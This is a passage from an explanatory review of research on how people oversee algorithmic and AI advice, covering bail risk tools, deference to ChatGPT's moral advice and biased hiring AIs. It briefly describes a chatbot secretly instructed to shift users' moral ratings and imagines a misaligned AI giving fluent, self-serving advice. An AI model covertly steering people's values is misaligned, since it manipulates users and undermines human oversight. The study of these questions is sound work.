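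Other evidence suggests that judges do use risk tools to protect themselves from blame. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts. Facing heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, the judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score only when it supports the decision has not adopted it as a standard. Esthappan also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges were more likely to override the scores with harsher decisions after a widely reported event, such as the arrest of an unrelated defendant for a violent crime while on release. Fear of blame would explain this well, but the news might also have made judges think that defendants in general were more dangerous.

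Mock-juror experiments in medicine suggest that people have reason to fear blame for contradicting an AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that Bernstein and colleagues asked potential jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors considered the radiologist more liable if an AI had found it.

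Agreeing with an AI can offer some protection from blame. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had advised standard care, they considered doctors who followed the advice less liable than doctors who rejected it. But when the AI had advised something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not shield doctors from liability. Judges may face a different public, but expecting blame is enough to affect their decisions.

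### A model of the cost of disagreeing

The private penalty that lowered a judge's threshold from 60% to 40% in the earlier bail example comes from the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, which also covers recommendations to release. Call that penalty *b*, and let *k* be the matching penalty for a needless detention against a recommendation to release. With *D* and *R* still standing for the harms of a needless detention and a wrongful release, the judge detains when the estimated risk is above

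*D*/(*D* + *R* + *b*) if the tool recommends detention, and

(*D* + *k*)/(*D* + *k* + *R*) if the tool recommends release.

Both penalties move the threshold towards whatever the tool recommends. Because they apply only to overrides that turn out to be mistakes, a judge who is certain that the tool is wrong will still override it.

McLaughlin and Spiess use a simplified court to show the harm this does. The judge and the tool each have one clue about a defendant, an independent random number between 0 and 1. The defendant will misbehave if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The tool recommends detention whenever its own number is above 0.5.

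Suppose this court handles 1,000 defendants, and the judge again has *D* = 3, *R* = 2 and a threshold of 60%. The tool recommends detention for 500 of them. For each of those 500, the chance of misconduct is double the judge's clue, up to 100%. With no penalty for disagreeing, the judge releases the 150 people whose clue is 0.3 or less. With the penalty that lowers the threshold to 40%, the judge releases only the 100 people whose clue is 0.2 or less.

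Of the extra 50 people in jail, 25 would have misbehaved and 25 would not. Detaining them prevents 25 × 2 = 50 units of harm and causes 25 × 3 = 75, so it does more harm than good by the judge's own standards. The judge detains them anyway to avoid the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this distortion is bad enough that the public would be better off if the tool gave no recommendation.

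The penalty can come from the judge's own regret instead of from voters or auditors, so it can apply even if nobody else learns of the mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same thresholds from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A loss here means doing worse than the recommended action would have done. If losses count twice as much as gains, *b* equals *R* and *k* equals *D*. The same judge's threshold is then about 43% after a recommendation to detain and 75% after a recommendation to release.

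The model needs adjusting to fit Albright's explanation of Kentucky. The recommendations there were lenient, so the penalty for departing from them is *k*. McLaughlin and Spiess expect *k* to be small in practice, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved. In Albright's explanation, judges instead already feared blame for any release that went wrong, and the recommendation took some of it away.

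Treat money bail as detention for simplicity, and suppose that the judge with *D* = 3 and *R* = 2 has always faced a penalty of 2.5 for wrongful releases. The judge has therefore been detaining everyone above 40%. If the legislature then takes all the blame for releases it recommended, the judge's threshold for those defendants rises to 60%, the level that the judge's own view of the harms supported all along. On this account, the recommendation freed judges to act on their own values.

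### When a tool stopped recommending release

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain someone during immigration proceedings. Until June 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then stopped the tool from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the change and found that the change cut releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

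ICE also altered the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool eventually recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers kept following it almost as often as before. Hausman reports that they had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. An officer who released someone against the tool's advice needed a supervisor's approval, and supervisors became more likely to overrule such decisions after the change. Disagreeing with the tool had more immediate consequences for these officers than for an independent judge.

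Hausman found an effect as large as Albright's, but it cannot be attributed to the recommendations alone, because the tool's flight-risk scores changed at the same time. Officers who saw a higher score might have released fewer people even if the recommendations had not changed. Hausman acknowledges that the data cannot show how much each change contributed.

Officers also knew what the government wanted. According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release recommendation to match an executive order on border security. That order dated from early in the Trump administration, so it does not easily explain a sudden drop in June. But it gave officers a reason to treat the new recommendations as instructions.

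### Whether the judges absorbed the recommendation

A Kentucky judge who had absorbed the legislature's standard would believe that moderate-risk defendants should not have to pay to leave jail, but a judge who was only trying to avoid blame might grant lenient bail without believing that. One version of Albright's abstract says that algorithms can work "through preferences as well as predictions", while the April 2025 version says that they may do so "by changing incentives". The later wording is safer, because a preference could be either a view about justice or a wish to stay out of trouble.

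Several details make absorption unlikely as the main explanation. Judges' use of lenient bail jumped as soon as the law took effect, whereas a standard that judges pick up through repeated exposure should spread gradually. Judges also still set money bail in about half the cases where the law advised against it. And if they had come to see jail as more harmful in general, they should have become more lenient towards some high-risk defendants too, but their decisions just above the cut-off barely changed. That last comparison does not rule out a narrower kind of absorption, in which judges adopted the legislature's cut-off itself.

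The effect also faded. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) reports that Megan Stevenson, a law professor, analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the law at first raised the share of people released without having to post bail by 13 percentage points, but more than half the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Kentucky replaced its risk tool in July 2013, which may account for some of the decline. Even so, judges who had absorbed the new standard should not have drifted back so far.

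The fading is also a problem for the blame theory, since judges could presumably still have pointed to the legislature in 2016. Perhaps they learned, as Kessler did, that the law is a weak defence once a crime is in the news. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the law, so judges would have had chances to learn this. They may also have found that nobody objected when they overrode the recommendation.

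### Separating fear of blame from a new norm

To tell whether judges follow a risk tool because they fear blame or because they have absorbed its standard, researchers would need more than bail records and the judges' own risk estimates. They would also have to ask judges, in confidence, what they would have decided if nobody could trace the decision to them. Judges who fear blame should often give a different answer from their official decision, while judges who have absorbed the tool's standard should give the same one. Judges who comply out of duty to the legislature might also answer differently in private, so researchers would need to vary the amount of blame judges face as well.

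Elections could help distinguish fear of blame from a change in values. If a judge follows the tool more closely as an election approaches, and less closely after winning it, fear of blame is the likely cause, since values should not change on that schedule. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* considers the related question of whether judges' use of risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia depends on how the judges are selected. It found that individual judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Tracking the same judges over time would be more informative than comparing different ones, who may have held different values to begin with.

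The answer matters because some remedies for fear of blame would not affect a new norm. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a tool should give the more intimidating recommendation less often, or give no recommendation in borderline cases. In their model, if withholding a recommendation creates no penalty, the tool can always be designed so that a judge using it does at least as well as the judge or the tool alone.

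It may also be possible to reduce the blame directly. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026) describes a mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read rather than a single read. Bernstein's jurors also held the radiologist less liable when shown data on the AI's precision. Neither experiment tested whether radiologists who knew about this protection would disagree with the AI more often.

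These remedies all assume that the overseer has a better judgment to fall back on. A judge who detains defendants out of fear could tell an auditor in confidence that the tool is too harsh, but a judge who has absorbed the tool's threshold would see no problem to report.

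## What moral advice from an AI does to moral judgment

A bail tool only implies a view on how much risk justifies jail, through a cut-off that somebody else chose. A chatbot can state a moral view openly, and when a user asks whether an act is right or wrong, it will often give a verdict, usually with an argument. A user who then changes their mind may have been persuaded by the argument or may have simply trusted the chatbot. The difference matters for oversight because a user who simply trusts the chatbot is no longer judging for themselves.

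### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

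The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one to each participant in an online experiment, attributing it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can hit a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

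The advice influenced judgments in both versions. On the bridge, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. The figures for the moral adviser were 72% and 17%, and the difference between the two advisers could be due to chance.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 20% said they would have judged differently. These figures alone don't prove that participants underestimated the advice's influence, because only about 19% of people, averaged across the two groups, needed to change their answers to produce ChatGPT's 38-point gap on the bridge dilemma. Stronger evidence is that the answers participants thought they would have given without advice still differed according to the advice they had read. In three of four comparisons, the difference was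 at least as large as in their real answers. If participants had known how the advice affected them, these imagined answers should have been much the same whichever advice they had read.

Krügel and his colleagues recruited 1,851 people for the experiment but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. People who followed the advice may find it easier to remember because it matches their own answer, so excluding those who forgot it could exaggerate the advice's effect. Participants also saw only one answer each, so they had no chance to notice that ChatGPT's answers contradicted each other.

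Later work suggests that the effect is real but varies by decision. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

Simple rewording is also less likely than it used to be to change a chatbot's moral verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found their moral verdicts fairly stable under superficial changes to the text. The verdicts were much more sensitive to whose point of view the story took, and flipped most often when the researchers changed the format of the question, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict.

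### The uncle's laptop

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday moral problems, because few people will ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one problem, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online and must decide whether to keep the promise or take the extra money.

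The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic advice was that keeping the promise would build trust and bring more joy than the money. The egoistic advice was that the extra $100 could pay for education or future upgrades, and that the uncle would probably understand.

In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, with advice that was either always altruistic or always egoistic. Half were told the advice came from ChatGPT and half that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants answered on a 100-point slider from the egoistic option to the altruistic one. People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end than people who read altruistic advice. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable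 than the AI.

They also rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Study 1 had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how much of the 13-point gap came from each kind of advice.

Study 2 measured people's answers before and after the advice. Its 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then tried an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

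After asking AdviceAI two questions of their own, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then saw AdviceAI's advice on a practice dilemma before returning to the laptop or car dilemma. The advice AdviceAI appeared to give on that dilemma was the text from Study 1.

Seeing absurd advice from AdviceAI did not make people less susceptible to its later advice. In the researchers' fitted model, egoistic advice moved answers about 18 points towards the egoistic option, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been sensible or ridiculous. Altruistic advice moved answers towards the altruistic option by about 6 points after sensible advice and 11 after ridiculous advice, but the gap between those two figures could be due to chance.

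The study was large enough to make this null result fairly informative. The useful adviser's two kinds of advice moved people about 24 points apart. Given the margin of error, a history of absurd answers could plausibly have reduced that gap by no more than about a fifth.

The size of the effect is less certain. In Study 1, the AI's advice made a statistically significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas, and the researchers chose two of those three for Study 2 because people's judgments about them were easy to influence. An AI's advice would probably matter less on a moral question picked at random.

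### Deferring and being convinced

If an unreliable adviser is as persuasive as a reliable one, perhaps people are ignoring the adviser and thinking about the argument, which can be good even when it comes from a bad source. Someone might have thought AdviceAI was hopeless and still been struck by the thought that the uncle would understand.

*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) defines deference partly by what sustains a belief. You might first hear from a friend that you should keep your promise, and then see for yourself why it matters. Your belief no longer rests on your friend's word, so it isn't deference. If you later learned that your friend had chosen the advice by tossing a coin, you would have no reason to change your mind, whereas someone who had merely deferred would. A person can also partly defer and partly see the reasons for themselves.

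Landes and colleagues tried to separate the two in Study 3, using 663 new participants. AdviceAI was useful throughout and always ended by recommending the egoistic option, but the support it gave differed by group. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies. Another read a bare recommendation, with a neutral restatement of the dilemma added to make the text about as long. The last group read that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that mythical squirrels favoured the higher price.

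The recommendation alone moved answers 6.9 points towards the egoistic option. Adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. Adding absurd reasons backfired, moving answers 6.9 points towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with an AI's recommendation as long as it "seems good enough", and look more closely only when something is obviously wrong.

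The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper's averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, roughly 3 more than the bare recommendation did. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points either way, so good reasons may have added nothing to the bare recommendation's effect or may have doubled it.

The bare recommendation may also have prompted participants to think of reasons. The laptop dilemma makes it clear that selling online brings in another $100, and the padding repeated both prices. A participant told to sell for more might have reconsidered the money and decided for themselves that it mattered, without trusting AdviceAI. To rule this out, the researchers would need a dilemma in which the case for the recommended option is hard to see without help.

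Participants' own accounts of how the advice affected them are inconclusive. Those who read the good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink, but their answers did not change significantly more than those of participants who read no reasons. Participants mostly rejected the idea that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change their answer.

### The bridge again, with and without an argument

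Another experiment gives firmer evidence that arguments add little. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reused two ChatGPT answers from their earlier work on the bridge dilemma, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Half of the participants saw an answer with its argument, and half saw only the recommendation. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed responses from 1,269 people who could identify their adviser and its advice.

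| Adviser and form of advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |

ChatGPT's advice produced a gap of 43 points when it included an argument and 54 points when it didn't. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests the argument is unlikely to have widened the gap by more than about 3 points. This limit is tighter than the one from Study 3, and the effect here is much larger.

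The researchers suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. They also suspect that people justify their choice afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to the adviser than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they found the same advice more plausible. On this account, people who could not justify their choice by the adviser's authority justified it by the quality of the argument instead.

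The reverse explanation is that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible. The label alone could have had this effect, if people expected little of a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised, so Krügel and his colleagues are wrong to argue that this explanation would require random assignment to have failed. Still, participants generally found advice more plausible when it came with an argument but were no more likely to follow it, so plausibility was apparently not why they followed the advice.

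The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), says more tentatively that advice "might offer" an easy escape. That caution is sensible, because the study used a single dilemma and asked for judgments only after the advice. Like the 2023 experiment, it also excluded people who misremembered the advice. ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time of the study, so these figures show how people respond to such advice but not what a current chatbot would tell them.

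### An AI that needed to give reasons

A smaller experiment in Moscow found the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people hear others give a wrong answer before giving their own. Their 165 participants, including a control group, judged 18 dilemmas related to the trolley problem. Some joined a video call with six actors posing as participants. Others heard a supposed AI, which was actually a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI gave answers that went against common moral norms.

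The AI gave one group only its answer and gave another group its answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The group that heard reasons conformed more, by 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect. Its conformity did not differ significantly from that of people facing the unanimous actors.

The three tests of reasons differed in much more than the reasons.

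| | Laptop or car | Bridge | Spoken AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 443 | 1,269 | About 83 |
| Dilemmas with test advice | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Advice | Take the egoistic option | Push or do not push | Go against common norms |
| Answer | Slider, before and after advice | Yes or no, after advice | Aloud and on a form, after advice |
| Effect of adding reasons | About 3 points, could be chance | None detected | Large increase in conformity |

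One way to reconcile them is that reasons matter when the advice would otherwise look like a malfunction. People in Moscow who heard a string of strange answers with no explanation tended to decide that the AI was faulty. In interviews, one called it "a soulless machine", and others thought its developers hadn't finished training it. A short justification may have been enough to remove that suspicion. This would fit the idea that people accept whatever seems good enough, since the reasons would only need to reassure them, not persuade them.

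The bridge results don't fit this explanation well. Pushing the stranger also goes against what most people believe, yet 77% approved of it when ChatGPT recommended it without giving reasons. People may accept one odd verdict more easily than twelve, or they may resist more when they have to answer aloud. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

The Moscow result may also be unreliable. Each experimental group had only about 41 people, and the measure of conformity is hard to interpret. The paper defines conformity in one place as the share of answers that matched the AI's or the actors' unusual choices, and in another as closeness to "predicted" answers based on the control group. But the control group heard no AI, so answers close to theirs should mean less conformity. The paper also describes the scripted answers as rule-based, while its discussion treats the AI's influence as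 a push towards judging by consequences.

In the same experiment, participants gave an answer aloud and also wrote one down privately. The spoken and private answers differed 56% of the time in the group with actors, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. Pressure from other people evidently made participants say things they didn't believe, much as a judge who fears blame might follow a recommendation without agreeing with it.

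Venerina and colleagues take the close match in the AI group as a sign that people had changed their minds. The match does suggest that people said what they thought. But someone the AI never influenced would also give the same answer twice, and the researchers did not ask anyone for a judgment before the AI gave its advice.

### After the chatbot has gone

If people have absorbed an AI's moral standard, they should keep applying it when the AI is no longer there. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall consequences. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

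The researchers needed to separate two attitudes that an ordinary dilemma lumps together. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care a lot about the rule against killing or not much about the four extra lives. So half of the dilemmas described a harmful act that did more good than harm, and the other half a similar act that didn't. If a person rejects a share *A* of the acts that do more good and a share *B* of the acts that don't, the standard calculation is

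consequences score = *B* − *A*, and rules score = *A*/(1 − *B* + *A*).

Someone who rejects 60% of the beneficial acts and 90% of the others scores 0.3 for consequences and about 0.86 for rules.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own outlook and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later the differences were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73.

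Lyu and colleagues say this suggests that people internalise the principles. They may, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so participants could have remembered their earlier conclusions about particular cases, or wanted to be consistent, without holding a new principle. Using different dilemmas in the final session would have been a better test.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found a change that lasted two weeks. Its 53 participants in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and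 then to 7.0. Ratings hardly changed for cases they discussed with a neutral chatbot.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would produce the same pattern, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. They also report that participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, and infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That inference goes too far, because nobody asked participants whether the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

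### The argument over moral deference

Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for people to defer to AI on moral questions, and the debate is older than chatbots. Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any ethical question as easily as a map app gives directions. Most people are happy to rely on a map app, but relying on Google Morals would seem wrong to many of them, even if its answers were always correct.

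One explanation is that the user gains a true belief without understanding why it is true. Alison Hills, a critic of moral deference, gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to have doubts. Instead of thinking the question through, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now do the right thing, but she can't explain why it is right, and she will struggle with cases her friend hasn't covered. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses this loss of understanding alongside another worry, that habitually trusting others on moral matters damages a person's character.

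*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people take moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl at school, and Susan can't tell whether it has become bullying. She knows she is inclined to excuse her friends, but not how strongly, so she can't correct for it. Asking somebody without that bias is the best she can do. Some people are also better than others at seeing when a moral rule applies, just as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a beginner misses.

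Sliwa thinks the examples are disturbing for other reasons. If a man has to phone a friend to find out whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit, the trouble is that he didn't already know the answer. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, makes the related point that even if understanding is better than taking someone's word, it does not follow that a person would do better to ignore reliable advice.

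David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If you would judge a certain kind of case correctly 70% of the time and an adviser would do so 90% of the time, deferring cuts your risk of acting wrongly from 30% to 10%. If you refused to defer so that you could develop your own understanding, other people would suffer for your extra mistakes.

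This is a strong argument when the adviser is better, but someone has to establish that it is. The 2022 version of ChatGPT gave opposite answers to essentially the same question. If it picked sides arbitrarily, it would be right about half the time, and a person who was right 70% of the time would do worse by following it.

Howell discusses another difficulty: checking an adviser's moral record seems to require already knowing the right answers. You can get around this by testing the adviser on cases you are sure about and then trusting it on harder ones. Study 2 gave people something like this test by letting them see how AdviceAI handled easier problems. When it did badly, they noticed and said they were less willing to follow it, but its advice on the laptop or the car swayed them just as much.

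Howell's distinctions between kinds of deference also help show which kind is dangerous for an overseer. Someone who stops eating meat because a scientist knows more about animal suffering is deferring mainly on a fact. Someone who asks a priest to weigh honesty against respect for parents, two values they share, is asking for help applying those values. Howell finds it most troubling when a person takes on a new value because the priest holds it.

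A judge who accepts an accurate risk score is deferring on a fact. A judge with a 60% risk threshold who accepts recommendations based on the same threshold is getting help applying it. But if the tool's threshold is 40%, a judge who accepts its recommendations is acting on somebody else's values, perhaps without knowing it.

Deferring to an AI can defeat the purpose of oversight even when the deference is fully justified. Sliwa and Enoch are concerned with how a person can act rightly, and following a better judge may be enough for that. But an overseer is there to provide a second judgment in case the first is wrong. If the overseer always defers, the decisions will be exactly as good as the AI's advice, and no one will catch the cases in which its values are misaligned.

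### Taking advice and auditing an adviser

None of these experiments gave people an overseer's job. Participants received advice and then said what they thought was right. They could not approve or reject an AI's decision, nobody asked them to look for signs that its values were wrong, and their answers did not affect anyone outside the experiment. People who know they are auditing an AI might form their own view first, or treat its arguments with more suspicion.

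Study 2 came closest to an audit, because the researchers told participants that their ratings would help to fine-tune AdviceAI. Participants judged the quality of its advice well, scoring the useless version about 71 points below the useful one. The useless advice showed them that AdviceAI could be incompetent, but gave them no evidence that it was pursuing the wrong goals. They might have been more wary if it had earlier recommended cheating a friend instead of giving useless advice about potted plants.

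The reaction to the absurd reasons is mildly encouraging, since it shows that people will reject advice when something is plainly wrong with it, but reasons involving sentient laptops are easy to recognise as absurd. The ordinary egoistic advice is a better model of what a misaligned AI might produce, because it was fluent and sounded sensible but favoured the adviser's preferred end over keeping a promise. People in Study 1 rated that kind of advice half as highly as the altruistic kind, yet it still shifted participants' judgments by about 18 points in Study 2.

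## Whether overseers notice a biased tool and keep its bias

Overseers at work see the same tool's output repeatedly and may know how its makers built it, so they have more chance to notice that its aims are wrong than people who try a chatbot for a few minutes. In some experiments, researchers give each person either a fair or an unfair tool and compare how people treat them. In others, they take an unfair tool away to see whether people keep deciding as it did.

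### Telling professionals that their AI discriminates

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The researchers asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. They told some of these professionals outright that the AI took gender and nationality into account.

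The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks a few months earlier. In one, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. In the other, they decided how much they would repay a lender whose loan of 100 points had grown to 300. The hiring professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

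The researchers used these results to train a fair AI, which considered an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, and a discriminatory AI, which also considered gender and nationality. The discriminatory AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 chose alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. The AI graded applicants overall and on each characteristic, so users of the discriminatory AI could see that it gave men marks for being male. The researchers also warned these users that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and assured users of the fair AI that relying on it would not.

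The two groups followed their AI equally often. They also rated the two AIs equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. How much the professionals said they relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it.

### What 55% agreement means

An early summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". According to the full report, they followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. These statements are compatible because someone who ignored the AI completely would still agree with it on about half of the pairs.

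Suppose that professionals follow the AI in a share *f* of their decisions and otherwise choose without regard to it, agreeing half the time by chance. Their agreement rate is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2,

which equals 55% when *f* is 10%. On this rough model, the AI decided about one choice in ten.

Professionals would have done better by following the discriminatory AI's recommendations. Bankers with this AI chose borrowers who repaid an average of 110 points, while the borrowers it recommended repaid 120. Hiring professionals chose people who had solved 60 sums, compared with 65 for the AI's picks. Following the fair AI would have helped less, raising repayments from 107 points to 115 and sums from 60 to 61. Professionals who chose alone did no better than random selection.

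Although the AI's influence was small, it changed whom professionals chose. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, but those with the fair AI did not. The discriminatory AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The full report finds this reversal mainly among male professionals. The discriminatory AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

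### Zero discernment without absorption

These professionals overrode the discriminatory AI no more often than the fair one, so their discernment was about zero. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is an imperfect test of whether overseers can tell good values from bad, for two reasons.

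The discriminatory AI was better at predicting performance, so professionals had a reason to prefer the fair AI if they cared about fairness and the discriminatory one if they cared about the bonus. These motives could have cancelled out. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. But professionals rated the two AIs as equally accurate, which suggests that most of them weren't making this trade-off and paid little attention to which AI they had.

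The other is that many of the discriminatory AI's recommendations were probably sound. An applicant with better grades for education and income could rank higher whatever their gender. A stricter test would include only the recommendations that gender or nationality had decided. The researchers came close to this by estimating the influence of each grade separately. The grades for nationality pushed choices towards Germans, while the grades for gender had only a marginal effect. So the professionals did not filter out the nationality grades, even though the researchers had warned them about this.

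Overseers can show zero discernment by approving everything or by mostly ignoring the tool, and these professionals were closer to ignoring it. The AI seems to have shifted everyone's choices slightly, but there is little sign that they absorbed its standard, because their own stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices as strongly with an AI as without one.

The same result eases another worry, that even a fair AI could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would score 7 at a job and a man 6, and an employer will hire the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. An employer who guesses badly might rate her at 8 and him at 5, and hire her by mistake. With an accurate AI, the employer would hire the man every time. If this had happened in the experiment, professionals' personal preferences would have influenced their choices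 more when they had an AI, but the influence did not increase.

The experiment did not directly test absorption, because nobody who used an AI chose again without it. The survey could partly substitute for such a test. After making their choices, the professionals compared men with women, and Germans with Italians, on honesty, work ethic and reliability, and said whether it was acceptable to choose applicants on such grounds. The researchers report these answers by country and sector, but the data are public, so the answers could also be compared between users of the two AIs. That comparison would show whether the discriminatory AI had changed anyone's stated views.

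### Following a biased AI nine times in ten

An American experiment found a much stronger influence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people recruited online to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers matched these four on quality. The fifth was unqualified.

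Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, the first without an AI. For the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates equally by race, with moderate bias or with severe bias. The bias could match or contradict racial stereotypes about high- and low-status jobs, which made six conditions including the one without an AI. The researchers took the moderate bias rates from the behaviour of three real language models. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other.

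Participants had to choose three people, so they could not choose equal numbers of White and non-White candidates. The table gives the estimated chance that they chose more White ones.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal by race | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White | 25% | 23% |
| Only White | 90% | 85% |
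| Only non-White | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI or an even-handed one, but when the AI was biased, they largely reproduced its bias, whichever group it favoured.

The 90% figure is the share of decisions that favoured White candidates, not their share of the interviews. Participants who favoured White candidates still chose two of them and one other candidate. If they did so 90% of the time and did the reverse in the remaining 10%, White candidates would get 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63% of the interviews. That is a big advantage for candidates who were no better qualified. By the same rough model as before, participants followed the severely biased AI in about 80% of their decisions, compared with 10% for the European professionals.

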